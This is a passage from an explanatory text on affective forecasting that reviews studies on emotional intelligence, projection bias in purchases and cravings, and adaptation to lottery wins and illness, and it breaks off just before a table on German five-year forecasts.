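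Researchers also disagree about what the scores mean. Hughes and Evans (2018), in *Putting ‘Emotional Intelligences’ in Their Place*, argue that the ability these tests measure belongs with other cognitive abilities, while self-rated emotional intelligence belongs with personality. *Ability-Related Emotional Intelligence*, the introduction to a 2024 collection of papers, raises the possibility that high scorers know a lot about emotions the way some people know a lot about tea, and that this knowledge has little effect on their lives. Testing whether high scorers are better at predicting their own feelings is one way to find out.

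### An election, an essay and a basketball game

Dunn and her co-authors gave the MSCEIT to 84 students in a psychology course at Yale in the autumn of 2004. On the day of the presidential election, the students predicted how happy they would be two days later if George W. Bush won and if John Kerry won, and they reported how happy they were when that day came. About a month later, they handed in a term paper and said what grade they expected. They also predicted how happy they would be if the grade was one or two steps higher than that, and how sad if it was one or two steps lower. They rated their actual feelings when they got the paper back three weeks later. All the ratings used nine-point scales.

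The researchers measured the size of each student's error and ignored its direction. Students who made larger errors about the election also tended to make larger errors about the paper (a correlation of .28), which suggests that people differ at least slightly in forecasting skill. Students with higher test scores made smaller errors on average across the two events, with each additional standard deviation in test score predicting an error .22 standard deviations smaller (β = −.22).

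In a second study, 38 students at Duke University predicted how excited they would be the day after a home basketball game against the University of North Carolina, which Duke lost. Students with higher test scores again made smaller errors, and the association was stronger than in the first study (β = −.49). In both studies, emotion management was the only one of the four abilities that predicted the size of the errors when the researchers controlled for the other three. The table gives the average error for students who scored in the lowest and highest thirds on emotion management.

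| Event | Lowest third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|
| Election | 2.14 | 1.29 |
| Term paper | 2.71 | 1.46 |
| Basketball game | 3.08 | 1.08 |

The students also rated their own emotional skills by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I am good at reading people's facial expressions." These ratings predicted neither the errors nor the test scores. At Yale, women made smaller errors than men, but emotion management still predicted the errors after the researchers controlled for this difference. At Duke, men and women did about equally well.

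The results are imprecise because there were so few students. The true correlation between total test score and error could plausibly be from −.01 to −.41 at Yale and from −.20 to −.70 at Duke. The Yale result also depends heavily on the election, since total scores predicted errors about that event (−.26) but hardly predicted errors about the term paper (−.11).

One reason for the weak relation may be that one or two events are a poor measure of anyone's forecasting skill. If errors about any two events correlate at .28, a standard formula puts the reliability of an average over two events at

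(2 × .28) / (1 + .28) = .44,

where 1 would mean no random error. A researcher would need about ten events to reach .80, a common standard for a test. Correcting the Yale result for the unreliable measure of skill would raise the correlation from −.22 to about −.33, still a modest relation.

### What a smaller error can mean

A student's error can be small because she forecast well or because her feelings happened to be close to a careless forecast. Rizeq (2024), in *Affective forecasting and psychopathology*, gives the example of two people who both forecast an intensity of 10 but have different errors because they later report 4 and 6. Dunn and colleagues checked whether high scorers had kept to the middle of the scale in either rating and found no sign of it.

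High scorers may also react differently from low scorers. In *Exploring the Mechanisms Mediating the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Subjective Well-Being*, Nicolet-dit-Félix (2026) had 151 people rate their feelings continuously while they looked at emotional images. Those who were better at recognising and understanding emotions reacted less strongly and more slowly, while those who were better at managing emotions reacted faster. Someone who can manage her emotions may also be able to make her forecast come true. A Kerry supporter who expects to be over the defeat by Thursday can phone a friend on Wednesday to help herself recover. The accuracy of her forecast will then reflect her skill at recovering as much as her skill at predicting.

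Another possibility is that high scorers remember their forecasts and want to be consistent with them. Dunn and colleagues argue that, if so, test scores should have predicted errors about the election, after two days, better than errors about the paper, after three weeks. Emotion management predicted both equally well (−.24), but the total score predicted errors about the election better, so their argument holds only for emotion management. They also reasoned that committed Duke fans would care more about being consistent, and found that the relation was no stronger among them. With 38 students, though, they could easily have missed a difference.

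Students with higher test scores made smaller errors, but they did not show less impact bias. For the paper and the game, scores were unrelated to whether students forecast too much or too little feeling. For the election, high scorers tended to predict more happiness than they felt, which meant overestimating their pleasure if they had voted for Bush and underestimating their disappointment if they had voted for Kerry.

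The study did not measure general intelligence, and Peter Salovey helped write both the test and the paper, so later work by other researchers is important. Michael Hoerger and others proposed in 2012 that emotional intelligence explains why people differ in forecasting, because it helps them notice and remember their reactions and use those memories the next time. In their experiments, students read descriptions of emotional pictures, predicted how the pictures would make them feel, and then looked at them. According to Christophe and Hansenne, students with higher emotional intelligence predicted their reactions more accurately, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive skills, and improved more with experience.

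The part about memory has some newer support. In another of Nicolet-dit-Félix's studies, 186 people looked at emotional images, and those with higher ability scores later recognised them more accurately. But forecasting depends on remembering how something felt, which is harder to check than memory for a picture.

Hoerger's team found that both ability tests and self-ratings predicted accuracy, but self-ratings didn't predict it among the students Dunn studied. Christophe and Hansenne also found no relation between self-rated emotional intelligence and error in forecasts about personal events (a correlation of −.05). However, they measured whether forecasts were too high or too low, so large errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Their study doesn't contradict the finding that people who do well on an ability test make smaller errors.

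### Knowing one's own temperament

People could also predict their feelings well by considering their own personality. In *Personality Neglect* (2010), Jordi Quoidbach and Elizabeth Dunn tested whether people do this. Generally happier students felt better than others two weeks after receiving their grades, but they had not predicted feeling better. In a second study, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad) and optimism were related to how people felt after Barack Obama's election but not to how they had expected to feel.

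Hansenne and Christophe (2019), in *Further Evidences of the role of Personality on Affective Forecasting*, found the opposite. They asked 105 psychology students in Liège to predict how they would feel on the day they received an exam result two months later. Eight hours after the results came out, the students answered a text message about how they felt. More neurotic students predicted that they would feel worse (a correlation of −.45) and did feel worse (−.33). Predicted and actual feelings correlated at .72.

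Neuroticism explains only part of that agreement. If it influences both ratings and does nothing else, it contributes

(−.45) × (−.33) ≈ .15

to the correlation of .72, or about a fifth. The students probably also had a good idea of how they would do in the exam. The question didn't ask them to imagine a particular result, so a student who expected to fail could correctly predict a bad evening without much insight into her emotions.

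*Realistic affective forecasting* (Hoerger, Chapman and Duberstein, 2016) covered a wider range of events, including football games, birthdays, Valentine's Day, film clips and an intrusive interview. Introverted and neurotic people expected less pleasant reactions than others did, and their actual reactions were less pleasant. Personality explained 30 per cent of the agreement between predicted and actual feelings. This is evidence of relative but not absolute accuracy.

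The timing of the questions may account for some of the disagreement. The Liège students reported their feelings the same evening, when the result was probably still on their minds. Quoidbach and Dunn's students reported theirs two weeks later, when their usual mood may have mattered more than their grades. If so, people might consider their temperament when they imagine their first reaction to news, but forget that it will also affect how they feel two weeks later. No study has yet tested this by asking the same people about the same event at both times.

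### Recognising where anxiety comes from

Emotional intelligence may also help people avoid the misattribution that Dutton and Aron looked for in their bridge study. Yip and Côté (2013), in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, studied whether people who understand emotions well can keep unrelated anxiety out of a decision. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research on Emotion From Psychological Science*, Yip and Côté first tested participants' ability to understand emotions. They then told some participants to expect to give a speech on video, had others prepare a grocery list, and measured how much risk each person took. Among people who understood emotions poorly, those expecting to give a speech took fewer risks. Anxiety about the speech had less effect on people who understood emotions well.

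The second experiment, according to Medical Xpress (2013), measured willingness to sign up for a flu clinic. The researchers told some people that their anxiety had nothing to do with the decision. Among those people, anxiety no longer affected those with poor understanding more than the others. They could evidently set the anxiety aside once they knew its source. In the experiments on attraction by Allen, Kenrick and colleagues, by contrast, pointing out the source of arousal did not remove its effect. A slight worry about a speech may be easier to mistake for a judgment about risk, and easier to discount, than a pounding heart.

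The researchers randomly assigned people to the speech or the grocery list, so the experiment gives good evidence that unrelated anxiety changed their choices. But they could not randomly assign the ability to understand emotions, and people who had it may have differed in other ways, such as verbal intelligence. The experiments also don't establish that taking more risk was the better choice. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Côté distinguishes unrelated anxiety from anxiety that comes from thinking through the decision. The second kind can be a useful warning, and a skilled person would still take it into account. Ines should discount her anger about the quarrel with her manager but listen to any dread she feels about seventy minutes of traffic.

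The skill that mattered in this research was understanding emotions, whereas in Dunn's studies it was managing them. That makes sense if finding the cause of a present feeling is a different task from predicting the course of a future one. Dunn and colleagues add that a lost election or a good grade produces fairly obvious emotions, so people need little understanding to anticipate them. An unwanted pregnancy might be a better test of whether understanding emotions helps people predict them.

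In a study of 149 people who played three gambling games, Sambol and colleagues also found that people who understood emotions better did better in two of the games, even after the researchers controlled for working memory. One was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn from wins and losses which decks of cards to avoid. Scores on the test of emotional understanding didn't predict results in the third game, in which players pump up a balloon for money and lose the money if the balloon bursts. Players don't have to predict their feelings in any of these games, so good results might come from noticing their unease about a bad deck or from some other kind of learning.

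### Depression, anxiety and trouble naming feelings

Rizeq reviewed 24 articles, all published since 2012, on how people with mental disorders or symptoms of them predict their feelings. Most found that people with more severe symptoms expected to feel worse. People with many different conditions predicted stronger unpleasant feelings. Expecting little pleasure from good events was more typical of depression and of anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure.

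Depressed people's gloomy forecasts are partly accurate, because they do feel worse. Mathersul and Ruscio studied 145 people, some with depression, generalised anxiety or both. The patients forecast a worse week than the healthy group and had one. But when the researchers compared people with the same actual feelings, the patients had still forecast more unpleasant feelings and fewer pleasant ones than the healthy group. Zetsche and others obtained similar results when they prompted 30 people with depression and 37 without it five times a day for four days.

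Depressed people's lower forecasts of pleasure can be more accurate than other people's. Suppose a healthy woman expects a party to be a 7 but would find it a 6, while a depressed woman expects a 4 and would find it a 4. The depressed woman's forecast is correct, but she may stay home because a 4 doesn't seem worth the trip, and so miss a small pleasure. In a study of 289 people by Marroquín and others, those with depressive symptoms expected less happiness than others from imagined good events, but about the same unhappiness as others from bad ones. Those who had also attempted suicide expected even less happiness from the good events, although there were only 27 people in this group.

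Not all the findings agree. Hezel and others compared 81 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or social anxiety disorder with 42 others before and after a coin toss for money, and found no difference between the groups' forecasts or feelings. Results can also depend on the method. When Wenze and others compared 120 students who had felt the same during a week, those with more depressive or anxious symptoms had overestimated their bad moods more. The relation disappeared when they subtracted actual from predicted mood. For studying how forecasts relate to illness, Rizeq prefers comparing people who felt the same, because this separates differences in forecasts from differences in feelings.

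These studies can't establish whether gloomy forecasts contribute to depression or result from it. Thompson and others found that people who had recovered from depression still expected fewer pleasant feelings over the next day and week than people who had never been depressed. Such forecasts could make people vulnerable to depression, or depression could cause them and they could persist after recovery. In a follow-up of 72 of Wenze's students, forecasting errors did not by themselves predict later changes in symptoms, although the effect of overestimating bad moods depended on how much stress the students were under.

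Some people have trouble predicting their feelings in a forecasting study, and reporting them later, because they find it hard to identify and describe what they feel. Psychologists call this alexithymia and usually measure it with a questionnaire. It is more common among people with depression and among autistic people. It could make forecasts less accurate. Someone who never clearly registered how she felt at the last party has little to go on when she imagines the next one, and may rely on other people's ideas of what parties are like. She may also mistake the tension of anxiety for illness or tiredness and look for a remedy that doesn't help.

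Alexithymia is also hard to study with forecast errors, because someone who can't tell what he feels may answer "5" both before and after an event and so appear to forecast perfectly. Measures that don't depend on naming a feeling, such as heart rate or whether he chooses to repeat the experience, would help show whether he lacks the feeling or just can't name it. Rizeq's review covers autistic traits and depression, among other conditions, but not alexithymia, so it is unclear how much of the difference in those groups' forecasts comes from trouble identifying feelings.

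### Can people learn to forecast better?

Almost all the evidence that emotionally intelligent people forecast their feelings better is correlational, so it doesn't show that training in emotional skills would improve forecasts. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to training and then compare their errors on later events. Sambol and colleagues leave the question of whether training improves decisions to future research. Rizeq calls for experiments that change people's forecasts and then measure whether their symptoms change.

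Some evidence exists on narrower kinds of help. Hansenne and Christophe cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Ellis and others, which found that attempts to influence health decisions by having people consider their future feelings had small but consistent effects on behaviour. This doesn't show that people's forecasts became more accurate, since a frightening but exaggerated forecast might also get someone to a screening appointment. Yip and Côté's second experiment shows that telling people where their anxiety comes from can help immediately, but they won't have someone to tell them the next time they are anxious.

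Knowing how well one predicts feelings may not help much either. Joyce He and Stéphane Côté reported in 2019 that people with more accurate views of their own emotional and cognitive abilities were no better adjusted than people with less accurate ones. Such insight might still help with particular decisions, for example by prompting a poor forecaster who is considering a job to ask people who already have it. But poor forecasters among Dunn's students would have had difficulty knowing they needed to ask, because the students' opinions of their own skill were unrelated to their scores.

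More accurate forecasts might not make people happier. The 2020 study *Biased Affective Forecasting* suggests that somewhat optimistic ones may support resilience and well-being, but it also cites evidence that optimistic people are more likely to gamble and less motivated when trying to quit smoking. A hopeful forecast can help someone through an unavoidable event, but she needs an accurate one when deciding whether to take a job.

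## Choosing for later while hungry, cold or craving

How people feel now influences their predictions of how they will feel later. Someone who does the week's shopping before lunch may fill her trolley as if she will be just as hungry on Thursday evening. Hunger does affect how much she enjoys a sandwich, but she forgets how much less hungry she may be when she eats it.

People expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) call this projection bias in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. People usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. A hungry diner, for example, knows she will want less food by the end of the meal but still orders too much. The only possible exception Loewenstein and colleagues know of is noise, which people expect to get used to but which tends to irritate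 them more over time.

### A formula for projection bias

Write u(c, s) for the utility a person gets from consuming c in state s. The state can be anything that changes her tastes, such as hunger, craving, the weather or how used she is to owning something. She is now in state s′ and wants to know how much she will enjoy c later, in state s. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that her prediction lies between the two:

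predicted utility = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the bias. If a is 0, she predicts correctly. If a is 1, she expects to enjoy c exactly as much as she would now.

Suppose a snack costs 4 and is worth 10 to a woman when she is hungry but 2 when she is full. She is hungry now, her a is 0.5, and she is ordering for a time when she will be full. She expects

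0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6,

so she buys the snack and gets only 2. If her a were below 0.25, she would expect less than 4 and rightly leave it alone, so a weak bias would do no harm here. The bias can also stop her buying something she would enjoy. If she is full and orders for a time when she will be hungry, she again expects 6. At a price of 7 she would turn down a snack worth 10 to her.

The formula uses one value of *a* for every kind of state, which Loewenstein and colleagues admit is too simple. Someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine can probably imagine thirst better than addiction. The formula also assumes that people know what state they will be in and misjudge only how it will affect their tastes. In practice, a hungry person may also wrongly expect to still be hungry later, but that mistake would lead to much the same choices.

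Owning something can also change a person's tastes. *Projection Bias* (Bushong, 2025), a set of lecture slides, gives figures from a 1995 experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler with 66 students at two universities in Pittsburgh. Some students saw a coffee mug and predicted how much they would sell it for if they owned it. At one university they predicted $3.73 on average, but asked for $5.40 once they had the mug. At the other they predicted $3.27 and asked for $4.56. Students who had made no prediction asked for even more ($6.46 and $4.98), so the others may have kept their prices down to match their predictions.

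### Snacks for next week

Hunger is a good test because everybody has had plenty of practice predicting it. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and the snack would arrive a week later at one of those same two times. They knew which time it would be when they chose. They could have an apple, a banana or an unhealthy snack (a Mars bar, a Snickers bar, crisps or coated nuts). The table shows the percentage in each group of 50 who chose an unhealthy snack.

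| When they chose | To eat when hungry | To eat when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Full | 56 | 26 |

People choosing a snack for the following week took their future hunger into account. Those who would receive it in the late afternoon were more likely to choose chocolate or crisps than those who would receive it after lunch. But people's present hunger also influenced them, even though it would have passed by then. Being hungry when they chose raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack by 22 percentage points for the afternoon and 16 for after lunch.

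Loewenstein and colleagues suggest taking people's true tastes from the two groups whose present and future hunger matched. By that measure, going from full to hungry raises the share who choose a Mars bar by 52 points, from 26% to 78%. Hungry people choosing for after lunch were 16 points above the correct figure, which implies that a is about 0.3. Full people choosing for the afternoon were 22 points below it, which implies about 0.4. These values are rough, because the share who choose a Mars bar does not measure how much they will enjoy it. Read and van Leeuwen also judged hunger by the time of day, so some of the "hungry" employees may have just eaten.

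A week later the researchers came back with all the snacks and let people choose again. Of the 99 who had asked for fruit, about 70 now took something unhealthy, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Projection bias can't easily explain this, because people switched even when they were about as hungry as the first time. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is, but they demand self-control from their future selves that they won't exercise now.

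Economists call this present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. It is easily confused with projection bias, because both make people abandon their plans. In *Times Are Changing*, Zhang (2021) separated the two in an experiment on tedious work, randomly varying people's state when they decided how much to do while keeping the delay before the work the same. Their state influenced their choices more than the delay did, so some behaviour that looks like impatience may come from tiredness at the moment of choosing. In Amsterdam, the employees whose hunger was similar on both occasions do seem to have been impatient, since most of those who had asked for fruit still switched. But a chocolate bar they could eat at once may itself have set off a craving they didn't have when they chose for the following week.

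### Hot and cold states

Psychologists call craving, hunger, pain, fear and sexual arousal hot states, and they call calm a cold state. People in one state have trouble imagining the other, which Loewenstein calls an empathy gap. In one experiment that Read and van Leeuwen describe, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried it and become curious.

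In 2007, Gary Badger and others studied a stronger desire, the craving of people recovering from heroin addiction. The thirteen participants were taking buprenorphine, a substitute that prevents withdrawal symptoms. The researchers asked what they would pay for an extra dose, either later that day or the following week. They asked either two hours before a scheduled dose, when the craving was stronger, or just after one. *State-dependent preferences, projection and attribution bias* (Schilbach, 2020) summarises the results for economics students. The table gives the median answers.

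| When they would get the extra dose | Asked just after a dose | Asked before a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Later that day | $50 | $75 |
| The next week | $35 | $60 |

A craving on Monday is a poor guide to how much someone will want an extra dose the following week, yet it added $25 to the price people put on that dose. It added the same amount for a dose on the same day, as if people expected the craving to last all week. With only thirteen people, the exact match could easily be a coincidence. Craving might also make people careless with money, whatever they are buying. But these people had long experience of craving and had taken extra doses before, so they were familiar with what they were predicting.

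Schilbach uses projection bias to explain why so many smokers quit and start again. In 2000, 41 per cent of American smokers stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7 per cent stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. On a day when the craving is weak, a smoker expects it to stay weak and decides to quit. When it comes back, she expects it to stay strong and abandons the attempt. Present bias alone explains this less well, because the first days are usually the most unpleasant, and someone who cared too much about the present would put off quitting. Projection bias is a plausible explanation, but the percentages don't test it, since many smokers presumably know the odds and think another attempt is worth making anyway.

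The formula assumes that people should choose by the taste they will have in the future state. That works for snacks but not for everything. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1984 about women who plan to give birth without anaesthesia, ask for it when they are in pain, and later regret having had it. Women who have given birth before do this too. A doctor who knew exactly how the pain would feel would still have to decide whether to follow the woman's plan or her later request.

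People also project their states onto others. In a study by Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein, visitors to a gym imagined three hikers lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised, and were therefore thirsty, were more alert to the hikers' thirst. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2024), in *Failures in Forecasting*, had people do a tedious task and then guess how willing other workers, some fresh and some tired, would be to continue. Their guesses depended partly on their own tiredness. Their tiredness seemed to distort these guesses more than their predictions about themselves, though the evidence for a difference is only suggestive.

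This suggests making predictions in a state like the one being predicted. Ines could try the seventy-minute drive at half past seven on a wet Monday instead of on a quiet Sunday afternoon. This remedy works less well for cravings, since people shouldn't have to become addicted to predict how addiction would feel.

### Winter coats

A mistake about a snack is soon over, but a coat lasts for years, and a buyer who projects today's weather onto all of them can overvalue it greatly. Bushong shows how. Suppose a coat will last for T days of possible use, counting today, and is worth m on an average day and x today. A buyer with projection bias is willing to pay

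x + (T − 1) × [m + a × (x − m)].

Suppose T is 100, m is $1 and a is 0.5. On a freezing day the coat is worth $3 to her, so she should pay at most $3 + $99 = $102, but she is willing to pay $3 + 99 × $2 = $201. On a mild day, when the coat is worth nothing to her, she should be willing to pay $99 but will pay only $49.50.

Suppose a coat is worth more than $80 to a shopper but less than $150. If she had only one chance to buy it, she would be about as likely to buy it by mistake as to turn it down by mistake. But she may pass the shop all winter, and if the coat costs $150, one freezing day is enough for her to buy it by mistake. If it costs $80 and she wrongly turns it down on a mild day, she can still buy it on a colder one. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore expect people to buy too many lasting goods, as long as returning them is harder than buying them.

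When returns are easy, some of these mistakes show up in a shop's records. The $150 coat seems worth $201 on the freezing day but only $100 on an average one, so a customer who opens the parcel on an average day may send it back. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for such returns in about two million catalogue orders of cold-weather items. They estimate that customers were 3.95 per cent more likely to return an item ordered on a day that was 30°F (about 17°C) colder. If customers normally returned 150 of every 1,000 coats, they would return about 156 of every 1,000 ordered on the colder day.

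The increase is small, but its direction is hard to explain if people choose well. Cold weather tends to last, so customers who order a coat on a cold day should soon get more use out of it and, if anything, return fewer. Someone who learned from the cold that she needed a better coat would also have no reason to return it. The weather on arrival also matters, because a customer who opens the parcel in warm weather may undervalue the coat and return one she would have wanted in January. Schilbach notes that the prediction about order-day weather therefore applies when the temperature on arrival is held constant.

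Conlin and colleagues also fitted a version of the formula to the orders and returns, and estimated *a* at about 0.5. That is close to the rough values from the Amsterdam snacks, though it depends on assumptions about how customers value coats and how much trouble a return is. We also can't tell from the returns whether customers misjudge their tastes or the weather. A woman who is cold when she orders may expect to love a warm coat or may expect a hard winter, and she would order the same coat in either case.

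### Cars, colleges and an outdoor cinema

Weather affects even car purchases, though cars cost much more than coats and buyers have more reason to think carefully. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 40 million vehicle transactions. People bought more convertibles in good weather and more four-wheel drives in bad weather, even though one day's weather has almost no bearing on the years they would own the car. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that buyers were also more likely to choose a black vehicle when it was cold. Similarly, home buyers paid more for a swimming pool in hot weather.

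Schilbach reports that people were more likely to return a convertible if they had bought it in good weather, and a four-wheel drive if they had bought it in bad weather. There are sensible reasons to buy a convertible on a sunny day. Someone who has already decided on one may wait for good weather to collect it, and a test drive with the roof down is more informative when it isn't raining. But neither reason should make buyers more likely to regret the purchase, so the returns count against both explanations.

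The rise in convertible sales on sunny days does not establish that buyers are showing projection bias. Busse and colleagues also consider salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out. On a sunny day, a buyer may notice a car's folding roof and choose the car for it, without thinking about how she will feel in November. This explanation is close to focalism, and sales records can't easily distinguish it from projection bias.

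Simonsohn (2010), in *Weather to Go to College*, studied 1,284 people who had visited a university known for hard work and not much fun. Those who came on a cloudier day were more likely to enrol. They probably weren't treating the clouds as information about the local climate, since that should have put them off. Simonsohn suggests that studying seems more attractive under a grey sky, and a survey supports this. The estimated effect was large, at about nine percentage points for a one-standard-deviation difference in cloud cover, and a sample of this size could easily exaggerate it.

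Buchheim and Kolaska (2017) found that the weather at the time of ordering affected how many advance tickets people bought for an outdoor cinema, although obviously only the weather during the film matters and customers could check the forecast. Customers pay for the tickets days before the film and get nothing from them in the meantime, whereas someone who buys a convertible can enjoy the drive home. Buchheim and Kolaska don't claim to know which mistake the customers made. Customers may have projected their present enjoyment of the sun, expected the good weather to last despite the forecast, or just found it easier to think of outdoor cinemas on a fine day.

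### Sales records and ratings

Levine and colleagues showed that the wording of a question can create much of the error in a forecasting study. Catalogue sales avoid this problem because customers aren't asked to predict how happy they will be. Customers also spend their own money, and one who returns a coat has judged the same purchase twice. Sales records cover enough people to reveal small effects. If customers normally returned 15 per cent of coats, an experiment would need well over 50,000 orders in cold conditions and as many in warm conditions to have a good chance of detecting the increase in returns that Conlin and colleagues found.

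But the records show only what people did. A customer may return a coat because the sleeves are too short, or keep one she never wears because she missed the return deadline. When people wrongly decide against a purchase, they leave no record, so one of the two kinds of mistake that the formula predicts can't be seen. A return shows that a customer preferred her money to the coat, but little about how much she disliked it.

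Ratings can provide some of the information that sales records miss. Records of car sales would show that BMW owners had paid far more than Escort owners and had mostly kept their cars, which would suggest that they were satisfied. But when Schwarz and Xu asked drivers about that morning's commute, they found that the two groups had felt much the same. A researcher could similarly phone coat buyers in February to ask how often they had worn their coats and how they had felt the last time they wore them.

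## Life changes and achieved goals followed over years

A wrong forecast about a marriage, an illness or a lost job can do much more harm than buying a coat that goes unworn, because these changes affect most days for years. But people also have years to get used to them. Psychologists use the term hedonic adaptation when a person's reaction to a change fades even though the change remains. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell suggested that people eventually return to about the level of happiness they started from, whatever happens to them. If that were true, anyone who expected a new circumstance to make a lasting difference to their happiness would be wrong.

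### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the best-known study of the idea, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, in 1978. They interviewed 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. All of them rated their happiness from 0 to 5 and also rated how much they enjoyed ordinary things such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke.

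| Group | Happiness in the past | Now | Expected in a couple of years | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The paralysed accident victims in the study were about a point less happy than the lottery winners and almost as far below the comparison group, though people often retell the study as proof that paralysed people end up as happy as lottery winners. The researchers were surprised that the victims still rated themselves above the middle of the scale and that the winners were hardly happier than their neighbours.

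Neither result shows adaptation, because Brickman and his co-authors interviewed everyone only once. The winners may have been overjoyed at first and then got used to the money, or the money may never have made them much happier. The ratings of past happiness don't show which happened, since they are memories, and people who have just lost the use of their legs may remember their old lives as better than they were.

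The study was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) put the study's average prize at $1.18 million in 2011 prices. By their conversion of its results, the winners were about 0.17 standard deviations happier than the comparison group, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6 either way, so the true difference could have been zero or almost three-quarters of a standard deviation.

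### Swedish winners years later

Lindqvist and colleagues had a much better design. In one Swedish lottery, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets in the same draw but did not win a large prize. In another, scratch-card winners appeared on a television programme where a second draw decided how much they got. Within each group of similar players, only luck determined who received more.

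The researchers surveyed these players in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draw. The invitation did not mention lotteries, and 3,362 people (69 per cent) responded. Each $100,000 of after-tax prize money raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Spread over 20 years, such a prize would pay about $6,000 a year. The benefit is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it seems to come mainly from greater satisfaction with personal finances.

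The effect on life satisfaction also showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000. The early winners may have differed from the later ones, and the survey didn't cover the first five years after a win, when an initial thrill could have worn off. But if winners had adapted completely, the effect would have disappeared. Swedish winners also spent the money slowly and worked only slightly less, contrary to the popular belief that winners soon squander their prizes.

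The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large as the effect on life satisfaction, and could be due to chance. This agrees with Schwarz and Xu's point that income affects how people evaluate their lives more than how they feel. But the Swedish evidence for that distinction is not very strong, because answers to the happiness and life-satisfaction questions correlated at .86, and the gap between the effects on happiness and life satisfaction narrowed when the researchers left out the largest prizes.

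If winning raised life satisfaction in Illinois as much as the Swedish study estimated, and the benefit grew in proportion to the prize, a study the size of Brickman's would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Nobody asked the Swedish players what they had expected, so their forecast errors are unknown. Both someone who expected $100,000 to transform her life and someone who expected no benefit after reading about Brickman's winners would have been wrong.

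An American experiment with cash payments had less encouraging results. Starting in 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Sarah Miller, Elizabeth Rhodes and others reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced stress only for a while and did not improve mental health after the first year. The recipients may have adapted. They also knew that the payments would stop, whereas Swedish winners could keep their money in the bank.

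### Dormitories and dialysis

In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert recorded the forecasts of students whose university was about to assign them to dormitories by lottery for the next three years. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable building than in an undesirable one. A year later, their building made far less difference to their happiness than they had predicted. Because the lottery assigned students at random, the study avoided the differences between groups that weaken the tenure study.

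The students had given too much weight to the buildings' location and physical features. Matthew Coleman notes in a review for the Happier Lives Institute (2022) that, when asked directly, the same students said social life mattered more to their happiness. They neglected it when comparing dormitories because it varied less from one building to another. People choosing between options naturally look at how they differ, but a large difference in floor space may matter less than a small difference in how well they get on with the people down the hall. Similarly, when Ines compares two jobs, she can see at once that one pays a fifth more, but she may not ask who she would have lunch with.

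Illness is harder to study because researchers can't assign it by lottery. In 2005 Jason Riis and others studied 49 people with kidney failure and 49 healthy people of similar age and background. The patients depended on haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, usually in several long sessions a week. For a week, a handheld computer prompted everyone to report their mood at odd moments. Coleman gives the average mood, on a scale from −2 to +2, as 0.7 for the patients and 0.8 for the healthy people. Healthy people thought their mood would average −0.4 if they were on dialysis, and patients thought theirs would average 1.2 if they were healthy.

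The healthy people were therefore about 1.1 points too gloomy about life on dialysis. The patients were also wrong, by about 0.4 points, although they had once been healthy. The comparison may make life on dialysis look better than it is, because the sickest patients were probably the least likely to carry a computer around for a week. Patients whose average mood is good may also still have good reasons to want a transplant, such as living longer or being free to travel.

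Coleman also describes a 2008 study of people who did get a new kidney. Before the operation, they expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, and it rose by about 15. Afterwards they remembered their life before the transplant as worse than they had rated it at the time. That false memory would make the operation seem to have helped them more than their ratings implied, so they would not notice that they had expected too much.

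People may adapt less well when they hope that a condition will end. In a 2009 study, patients with a reversible surgical opening in the bowel were less satisfied with life than those with a permanent one. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two operations, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the idea that people stop resisting a misfortune once they know it will last.

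### Five-year forecasts in Germany

The German Socio-Economic Panel interviews the same people every year. From 1991 to 2004 it asked them how satisfied they were with life, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2017) used more than 180,000 of these interviews to compare how satisfied people expected to be, when asked just after a major event, with how satisfied they were five years later.

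They measured each change from the person's own level more than three years before the event. They also adjusted for age, because young Germans tend to expect too much of the next five years and old Germans too little. In the table, a negative error means life turned out better than people forecast. The errors were calculated from unrounded figures.

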